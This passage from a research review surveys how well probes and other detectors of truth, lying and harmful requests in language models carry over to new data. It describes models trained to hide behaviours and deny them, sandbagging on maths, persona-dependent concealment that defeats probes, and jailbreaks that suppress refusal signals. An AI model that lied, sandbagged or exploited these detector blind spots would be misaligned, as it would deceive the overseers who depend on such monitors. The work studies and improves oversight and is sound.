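Poulis and colleagues made statements harder to check without changing their subject. A probe fitted on statements that exactly two of two listed cities are in a country had an AUROC of about 1.0 on statements of that kind. Its AUROC fell to about 0.6 on lists of five cities, and even a probe fitted on the longer lists reached only about 0.75. Performance dropped sharply once a list had three cities, when the model had to count as well as check each city against the country. Similarly, a probe fitted on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three.

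These failures may occur because an eight-billion-parameter model has not worked out the count by the end of the sentence, rather than because the truth direction has changed meaning. In that case, the model's activations would contain no judgment of the statement's truth for the probe to detect. Settling this would require comparing the probe's errors with the model's own answers, which Poulis and colleagues leave to future work.

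They also placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes fitted with and without the question pointed in quite different directions, whereas differently worded questions gave similar probes. Probes fitted without the question lost accuracy on prompts that included it, especially for arithmetic in the middle layers. The question also made truth directions more similar across some tasks. Probes fitted on arithmetic worked almost perfectly on simple facts about cities when the question was included, but only to a limited extent without it. Neither version helped with counting. A developer who adds such a question to improve a probe therefore has to refit the probe.

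### Medical questions

Studies that move a probe to a new dataset usually change style, subject and the construction of wrong answers at once. Mishra and colleagues separated these changes. Their probes lost about 0.10 AUROC on a new style, as described earlier, but only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training. The loss averaged 0.21 on the exam collection MedMCQA, but was 0.12 on another, the medical part of the MMLU benchmark. Probes trained on MedMCQA also transferred poorly to the original collection, with an AUROC of 0.607.

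Training on a mixture of styles recovered about 0.06 of the loss from style, mostly on clinical shorthand, which had been the hardest style. The original probes also carried over to patients' forum questions in the two larger of the four models, where they scored 0.695 and 0.680. They scored 0.606 and 0.542 in the two smaller models.

The forum questions were further from the training data by surface measures than either exam collection, so how unusual a text looks is a poor guide to whether a truth probe will work on it. The clinical notes and casual chat also support this. They were six to seven times as hard for a language model to predict as the original questions, but they lowered the probes' scores only moderately. The probes still had trouble with negation, and their most confident errors included classifying correct sentences that contained it as false.

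For the two larger models, asking the model whether an answer was correct and using the probability of "Yes" worked about as well as the probe. Its performance also dropped less when the style changed.

### Many truths, or one truth poorly recovered?

Some researchers conclude from these failures that language models have several separate notions of truth. Others conclude that models have a single notion, which probes recover poorly because other features correlate with truth in the probes' training data. If models have a single notion, breaking those correlations in training should help probes with new kinds of statement, whereas if they have several, more data should help only with the kinds it contains.

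Results on plain factual statements suggest a single truth direction. Training probes on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements improved their performance on data unlike either, and probes transferred between definitions, facts, logic and fiction. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and others (2024), in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while training on more than 40 datasets made transfer robust. Probes for simple facts found a more stable direction in the middle layers of the model that Poulis and colleagues studied.

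The many-truths view fits the results better when the model plays a role or gives in to pressure. Probes for several types of truth still did badly on sycophancy. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on answers that models gave while playing people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same role. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that several kinds of activation probe lose much of their accuracy on models trained to lie.

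Ying and colleagues' spectrum is consistent with all of these results, but also with almost any other pattern of transfer. A sharper test would train a probe on every domain except one, test it on the domain left out, and repeat this for each domain. If probes trained on all other kinds of lying still failed on sycophancy, that would favour many truth directions, while success would favour a single one. Training on every domain together can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each test domain is also in the training data.

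Current evidence suggests that a single, fairly general truth direction is a good approximation for simple statements that a capable model can check from memory, if the probe uses a suitable layer and its training data include negations. The approximation is poor for claims made while playing a role or under social pressure.

The values in the table are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. Haller et al. and Dies et al. refitted their probes after the shift, while the others tested their original probes.

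| Shift | Study | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative to negated, layer 8 | Poulis and colleagues | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Definitional to empirical truth | Ying and colleagues | Above 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Truth types to either kind of lying | Ying and colleagues | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying to truth types | Ying and colleagues | Above 0.95 | About 0.28 |
| Lists of two cities to lists of five | Poulis and colleagues | About 1.0 | About 0.6 |
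| New medical specialty | Mishra and colleagues | – | 0.03 lower |
| New style of medical question | Mishra and colleagues | 0.775 | About 0.68 |
| New exam collection: MMLU | Mishra and colleagues | 0.775 | About 0.65 |
| New exam collection: MedMCQA | Mishra and colleagues | 0.775 | About 0.56 |
| Typos, word order, translation | Haller and colleagues | At least 0.96 | Lower, by an amount that depends on the change |
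| Invented statements redefined as true | Dies and colleagues | – | 4.8% to 40.6% of verdicts changed |

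## Lie detectors outside the lies they were trained on

Truth probes do badly when a model plays a role or gives in to pressure, and it may well lie in those situations. Detectors built specifically for lying have a further problem, because "lying" covers several kinds of behaviour.

- If it has learned the wrong capital, this is only a *false statement*.
- If it represents the capital as Canberra, this is a *knowing falsehood*.
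- If a prompt told it to answer wrongly, this is an *instructed falsehood*.
- If it answers wrongly to give someone a false belief, for instance to look less capable on a test, this is a *strategic lie*.

A model that states a falsehood on instruction, or lies as part of a strategy, normally also knows that the statement is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) concentrates on strategic deception because a model that plans to deceive might also undermine ordinary tests of its behaviour.

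Suppose a developer trains a detector on a model's honest answers and on falsehoods the model was instructed to tell. The detector gives 1 point if the model represents its answer as false and 3 points if the prompt asks for deception, and it flags any score above 2.

| Answer | Represented as false | Prompt asks for deception | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Canberra", to an ordinary question | No | No | 0 |
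| "Sydney", after an instruction to lie | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| "Sydney", to look less capable | Yes | No | 1 |
| "Canberra", despite an instruction to lie | No | Yes | 3 |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of answer, and the detector classifies both perfectly. But it misses the strategic lie and flags the truthful answer in the last row. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the truthful answer scores higher than the lie.

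### A corrected threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published one of the best-known lie detectors in 2025. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct factual statements under two system prompts, one asking it to play an honest person and the other a deceptive one, and fitted a logistic-regression probe to tell the two conditions apart. They left out the end of each statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that this stops the probe from relying on whether the statement is true. The probe therefore learns whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probe on new kinds of deception, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (*sandbagging*).

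Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their lie detector had recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. In June 2026, Cooney and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The original paper described averaging the token scores within each response and setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceeded it. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all responses. With the threshold set as the paper described, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

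Since recall fell, the pooled threshold must have been lower than the intended one and flagged more than 1% of the ordinary responses. This can happen, for example, if long responses, which supply most of the tokens, score low. The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROC, but an operator who relied on the published recall would have expected to miss at most 4% of such lies instead of 27%.

### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

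The main aim of Cooney's team was to compare lies that a prompt asks for with lies that a model has learned through training. They tested four detectors:

- The *Apollo probe* is the one described above.
- The *Did-You-Lie probe* is new. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
- The *unrelated-questions classifier* asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie. It uses the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each.
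- The *reasoning judge* is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

The team fitted the first three separately for each model, including each model trained to lie, so any failure on those models can't come from applying an old probe to a changed model.

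For the first test, they prompted 31 models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions honestly or falsely. They used 64 prompts of each kind, with motives ranging from direct instructions to pressure and role-play. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

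For the second test, they trained two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models separately on each of seven hidden behaviours, and trained them to deny the behaviour when asked. One of the 14 resulting models didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13. One of the behaviours is treating the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model with this behaviour reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does and then replies that it doesn't.

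The researchers looked for the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning. Because they had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, they also tested some of the beliefs on unfamiliar tasks. The two base models used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of these tasks on average. Models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

The table gives median results. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

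| Detector | Balanced accuracy: told to lie | Balanced accuracy: trained to lie | AUROC: told to lie | AUROC: trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Badly placed thresholds explain part of this. The team set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. At that threshold, an Apollo probe with an AUROC of 0.75 was barely better than guessing, although its scores still carried useful information. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes had the same AUROC on trained liars, so the Did-You-Lie probe's higher balanced accuracy probably came from a better-placed threshold. All three detectors also became worse at ranking lies above honest responses.

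To test whether training was responsible, the team gave an untrained Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of lie even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline. But this comparison covers only one secret in one model, and training that produces lying by accident may leave different traces.

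The reasoning judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had discarded responses in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, which favoured lies that a reader of the reasoning could catch. On Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, the judge scored only 0.53 in the first test.

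### Did the models believe otherwise?

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as another colour. It may instead have adopted the new belief, or learned the answer as a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare the reflex to a dog that whines at the door when it wants to play in the garden. The owner wrongly concludes that the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened, rather than be trying to mislead the owner. Whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical would be some evidence of which is true. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may similarly have no aim of making Alice believe anything.

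False answers elicited by a prompt may also not be lies. A model told to play a dishonest character may be following instructions in what it treats as fiction. A prompt can also change what the model represents as true, so that an answer contradicting its earlier one is sincere. The same doubt applies to the sycophantic lying discussed earlier.

Cooney's team surveyed seven families of openly available models trained for lie-detection research and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The makers of one sandbagging family wrote that their models probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging. An earlier model trained to treat users as female still assumed they were male 23% of the time.

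Many of these models were built on Llama-3.3-70B, which is also unreliable when asked about itself. Without any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Using such a model's confessions as labels will introduce errors.

A label can change meaning on new data, just as a detector can. In one widely used test, models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. An answer counts as a lie if the model gets the question right in harmless contexts but wrong when a correct answer might help someone do harm. Cooney's team had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If 34% of the labelled lies were honest answers, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of only 66%.

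Better verification runs into a circularity:

1. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite.
2. Finding a belief that the model's own statement denies is itself a form of lie detection.
3. So a test with verified labels can contain only lies that some method can already detect, at least in some setting.

This may leave out the hardest lies. It also favours detectors that use the same kind of evidence as the labels, as happened with the reasoning judge. Researchers can look for evidence of the belief in the model's activations, its training or its behaviour in other settings, but Cooney's team don't consider any of these sufficient alone. For example, behaviour in a neutral setting shows what the model believes there, but the prompt that produces the lie may change that belief.

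How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. An auditor looking for hidden goals could benefit from a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, and could test it without determining what the model believes. But a developer who wants to claim there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a certain goal needs a detector that tracks the model's beliefs. The team conclude that current methods are far from supporting such claims.

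### From one kind of lie to another

Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lie, some prompted and some trained, and found that existing detectors were often near chance. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used its data to measure transfer directly. They fitted small neural-network probes to four language models that had sometimes been told to lie about whether a statement was true. They then applied the probes, without refitting, to three other settings:

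- In the *convincing game*, the model claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself.
- In *harm-pressure knowledge report*, it denies knowing an answer to a user who has stated a harmful intention.
- In *harm-pressure choice*, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. This is the test whose answer key Cooney's team questioned.

With the most training data and full access to the models, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the other kinds. On harm-pressure choice, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Faulty labels may have lowered these two figures, but would be unlikely to reduce a good detector to chance. Llama's probes transferred best to the convincing game, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly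 learned to detect the effects of such a prompt.

More training data of the same kind made transfer slightly worse. As the number of transcripts grew from about 560 to 3,000, AUROC kept rising on the lie used in training but fell by around 0.02 on average on new lies. A developer who checked only the test split for the original lie would have seen steady improvement.

The same pattern appears in detectors that don't read activations. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, published by Anthropic in August 2026) tested Gemma 3 language models fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer whether the model in it had lied. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, including denying an ability, agreeing with a mistaken user and defending a company to the public. They trained the detectors on half the types of lie and tested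 them on the rest.

Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in training. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the original model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a prompt alone. Training on more types of lie didn't improve transfer. Detectors trained on false denials of one ability did work on deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretending to lack an ability. But training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

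Their labels were also uncertain. About a quarter changed when another model reviewed the candidate lies with full information about how they arose. In one setting, models tended to choose an answer marked with a star and then justify it without mentioning the star. The researchers had labelled the explanation a lie, but the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice. If so, nothing in the model would mark the explanation as false, and a detector couldn't learn to recognize it as a lie.

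### One kind of deception or several?

If deception takes several forms inside a model, a detector trained on one form might miss the others. Natarajan and colleagues investigated this by changing only the pair of prompts used to train Apollo-style probes. Some of the 57 pairs they wrote targeted a type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or giving in to pressure, while others varied the wording. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer.

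| Probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Original prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a set of answers in which models contradicted known facts under pressure. The original probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing. A probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

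The 0.797 overstates what a developer could achieve, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe after seeing the test scores. The highest of many noisy scores will usually beat the average even if the probes are equally good. Further tests on synthetic data partly address this objection, because a matched probe often beat the original when the researchers knew the type of deception in advance. But an operator may not know which type to expect.

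Uninstructed lies matter most in deployment, yet most of lie detectors' training data come from models told to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The spontaneous lies were told in scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive without instructing it to.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
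| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

Probes fitted on spontaneous deception performed almost as well on instructed deception, while those fitted on instructed deception lost about four points on spontaneous deception. These are the best results from several choices of token position, so they may understate the usual loss. The loss was much larger when probes had to identify the kind of deception. Those fitted on instructed examples recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although they classified over 99% of honest answers correctly.

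The deception directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 for random directions, so they partly overlap. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, which would force a probe to learn something more general. Another possibility is that the labels for spontaneous deception, which a language model assigned by reading the responses, were less closely tied to features of the prompt. The study covers one model, and another model wrote the scenarios.

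Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, uses a toy task on small models to argue that probes can miss a model that believes its harmful conduct is right, because what it says matches what it believes. A lie detector that doesn't flag such a model hasn't changed meaning, since the model isn't lying. The operator's only mistake would be to assume that a model that isn't lying is safe.

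### Restricting what a probe can use

Some researchers try to improve transfer by limiting the directions a probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* uses principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. A language model reads the examples that score highest and lowest on each component and rates how strongly the contrast between them suggests a general form of deception. A probe then uses only the highest-rated components. This lets the meaning of the label influence the fit, whereas an ordinary probe learns only from the labelled examples.

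On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new probe closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an ideal one on reports about insider trading. For example, if the ordinary probe scored 0.70 and the ideal one 0.90, the new probe would score about 0.86. On sandbagging, it closed only 25% of the gap. The directions that ordinary probes weighted most appeared to encode surface features of the training data. The evidence comes from one fairly small model and three test datasets.

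Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, choose the directions their probes use before looking at any labelled lies. For deception, they had a model answer the same questions while playing eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and also as its usual self. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions along which the characters differed. The probes then received only each response's positions along the first three of these directions.

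Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, the restriction improved transfer between most pairs of datasets. It sometimes hurt when training and test examples came from the same dataset, as we would expect if it removed clues that help only within that dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between groups. Mahadik and Skapars tested only models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the groups reflect the models or the characters they chose.

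### Probes trained on 28 families of falsehood

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the research organisation FAR.AI, provides the strongest evidence that lie detectors can work on lies unlike those they were trained on. It divides knowing falsehoods by how an observer could recognize them. A *contextual* falsehood contradicts something in the conversation, as when a model reports that a test passed after a tool has shown that it failed. Recognizing an *introspective* falsehood requires knowledge of the model itself. For example, two models can deny having the same hidden goal in the same words when only one of them is lying.

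Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label, so the researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, balanced between falsehoods and honest answers. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from several layers and many tokens. To score a response, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the probe's score for one prepared answer from its score for the opposite answer. This removes any bias that the conversation adds equally to both scores.

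They then tested the probes on introspective falsehoods, using the seven kinds of trained liar from Cooney's team and one new kind. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denials of its hidden goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed at maths.

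The median AUROC of 0.908 is well above the 0.75 of the earlier probes, but the studies differ in more than training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues used larger probes and a different scoring method. They also kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not, which could have made the cases clearer. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the falsehood, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913.

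The probes also did well on other introspective falsehoods. Some models developed in China give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, and the probes detected these with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest of these models. The test excluded answers that the labelling model did not label as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so ordinary answers would probably be harder to classify.

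The probe's accuracy can still depend heavily on context. The researchers trained the new model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, at a 2% false positive rate, when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but it caught only 2% when the prompt described a free user, with the same model weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would learn little about how it treated enterprise customers.

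They offer a similar explanation for the maths model, on which the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Cooney's team had found that these models reason about underperforming when they do maths, but they may not represent the habit when someone simply asks about it. If they don't, the denial was wrongly labelled a lie, and its low score was correct. The increase supports this explanation, but the example may also have made an existing belief easier for the probe to detect.

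## Harmfulness detectors on unfamiliar requests

Labelling lies is hard because researchers can't directly observe what a model believes. Harmfulness detectors usually score the user's request, which anyone can read, but their labels can still be unreliable because researchers use the word "harmful" for several different properties of a request.

### What a "harmful" label records

A prompt's harmfulness label often records only which collection the prompt came from. Researchers take harmful examples from a collection of only harmful prompts, such as AdvBench, and harmless ones from a collection of everyday requests, such as Dolly. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 collections, many of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. In data like these, any feature that identifies the collection also predicts the label. Such features are easy to find, since a linear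 classifier could identify a prompt's collection from Llama-3.1-8B's activations 89% of the time.

Harmfulness probes can pick up differences between collections of harmless prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts in one benchmark with an AUROC of 0.933, and also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.792. An early-layer probe was better at telling the harmless collections apart (0.866) than at detecting harm (0.643).

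Other labels record either a dangerous topic or a judgment that a model should refuse. The two can differ, for example when a programmer asks for help finding security holes in their own code. An attacker might ask about the same topic, but most developers would want the model to help the programmer. The wording of a request also may not show who is asking or why, so *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) labels only the action requested, not the person's intentions or authorization.

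### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a "harmful" probe might instead be detecting that the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by using harmful requests that models had answered and harmless ones they had refused.

| Request | Harmful? | Refused? |
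| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, handled correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless, handled correctly | No | No |
| Harmful, but the model complies | Yes | No |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | No | Yes |

The activations of requests that the model handled correctly formed two clusters, one of refused harmful requests and one of accepted harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues checked which cluster the mishandled requests were closer to. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests tended to lie near other harmful requests, even when the model complied. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn, the harmful requests that the model complied with lay near other accepted requests. Zhao and colleagues also reported that the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

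*HARC* (2026), which builds on this work, shows how easy it is to confuse the two. It computes both as mass-mean directions from harmful and harmless prompts, changing only the token position between them.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to separate their effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

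This shows that the directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm, because "No" is also a natural word for refusing. The refusal direction produced "No" for harmful requests too, where the correct answer was "Certainly". The researchers suggested, in reply to a reader of their LessWrong post about the paper, that this direction may elicit words of refusal directly rather than a decision to decline.

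Some *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, so a probe that tracked the refusal signal would miss them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of successful jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a text classifier trained to detect unsafe content. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a detector fitted on one kind of harm may work less well on another.

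### From 98% to near zero

The best-known evidence against harmfulness probes comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the last-token activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate when tested on a held-out 20% of the data from one harmful and one harmless collection combined.

A classifier that counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes, with most accuracies above 95%. The familiar test is therefore easy to pass without understanding harm, but this doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words. On XSTest's matched prompts, Tsatsos's probes clearly beat word-based classifiers, but they lost much of that advantage on prompts from another source.

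Wang and colleagues then trained probes on harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested the probes on three new collections. The table gives the range of results across the seven models.

| Harmful training set | Dolly: correctly called harmless | HarmBench: correctly called harmful | AdvBench: correctly called harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
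| BeaverTailsEval | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

An operator who used these probes with their original thresholds would miss most attacks. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall, and a probe that never flagged anything would score 0% on both and 100% on Dolly. An accuracy of 0% on either benchmark therefore doesn't mean that the probe ranks harmful requests below harmless ones.

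These flag rates only loosely constrain how well the probe ranks prompts. If a probe flags a share f of harmless prompts and a share t of harmful ones, its AUROC must lie between t(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − t). With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, the probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. The flagged Dolly prompts therefore score above every HarmBench prompt, but the rest of Dolly could all score below HarmBench or all above it, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.898. The ranking is no longer perfect, but much of the failure could be threshold drift.

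David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, directly measured how well linear probes rank malicious prompts above harmless ones. They trained the probes on 12 of 13 benchmarks and tested them on malicious prompts from the remaining one and a shared pool of harmless prompts. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | HarmBench AUROC | HarmBench recall | AdvBench AUROC | AdvBench recall |
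| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 24% | 0.98 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.89 | 31% | 0.99 | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.85 | 17% | 0.98 | 21% |

The Gemma probe ranked AdvBench prompts above harmless ones 98% of the time but caught only 21% of them at this strict threshold. On HarmBench, the ranking was also worse. David and Fomin caution that the absolute values are less reliable than differences between conditions because the scores come from separately fitted probes.

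*The Entanglement Wall* also separates poor ranking from threshold drift, by pairing harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and a similar form. In the cases it calls an "entanglement wall", probes that had ranked their original data well ranked these pairs much worse, and choosing a new threshold still left errors on held-out pairs. Threshold drift therefore can't fully explain such failures.

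### Were the probes detecting questions?

In the training data of Wang and colleagues, harmfulness may correlate with being phrased as a question. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval consist mostly of questions. AdvBench and HarmBench contain mainly instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would miss most of their requests.

Question detection can't fully explain the probes' results. A question detector would miss a typical AdvBench prompt, such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally". But it would also flag the many Dolly prompts that are questions, such as "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?", and the probes flagged only 5% to 21% of Dolly prompts.

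A probe that used both clues would fit the results better. For example, it could give one point for a harmful subject and one for a question, and flag any score above 1.5.

| Request | Harmful subject | Question | Score | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless instruction (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Harmful question (training) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| AdvBench's firearms instruction | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
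| Dolly's hardwood question | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

A probe that detects harm only in requests phrased as questions would classify its training data perfectly, miss harmful instructions and seldom flag harmless questions. That would explain the low recall without implying that the probes ignored harm. Wang and colleagues didn't separate the form of a request from its source, but running the same probes on AdvBench rewritten as questions would test this explanation.

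### Harmless copies of harmful prompts

Their next experiment changed the content of harmful prompts but kept the form. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words with harmless ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. They trained probes to separate Alpaca or Dolly from one of four collections of harmful prompts, then tested the probes on the harmless version of that collection.

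The probes classified at least 98.6% of the original data correctly, but they correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, that share rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the way the harmful prompts were phrased.

Most of the cleaned copies triggered a false alarm, which is strong evidence that the probes respond to more than harmful content. The recovery after rewording is harder to interpret because the experiment didn't include reworded versions of the *harmful* prompts. If the probes classified those as harmless too, the recovery would only show that rewording pushes every prompt toward the harmless side. This is plausible for the probes trained with Alpaca, because a language model also wrote that dataset and GPT-4o's rewordings may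 resemble it in style.

The probes also reacted to alarming words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts as harmful. Tsatsos's probes, trained on both harmful and harmless XSTest prompts, generally did better on OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts. However, the test sets differ, so the improvement may not come from the training data.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the failures depended on their choice of probe:

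- Probes at the first, middle and last layers of three models caught only 23% to 46% of AdvBench.
- Base models gave much the same results as chat models.
- Logistic regression and a small neural network also called only about 23% to 30% of cleaned prompts harmless.

They conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. But the layer and base-model comparisons all used Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval for training, and the classifier comparison also kept the training data fixed. These comparisons rule out several other explanations, but they don't test whether better training data would help.

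When asked whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so the probes' failure doesn't show that the models lack the concept of harm.

### Google's probes for cyber-misuse

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, published in January 2026, used much more varied data. Kramár and colleagues trained mainly on short prompts, including cyberattack requests labelled by security experts. They also included harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past data breach happened. They then tested several kinds of shift:

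- *Long context* hides an attack request in a prompt filled with computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.
- *Multi-turn attacks* begin innocently and become malicious over several messages.
- *Known jailbreaks* apply published techniques to harmful requests.
- *Automated red teaming* has Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise a harmful request inside a story.

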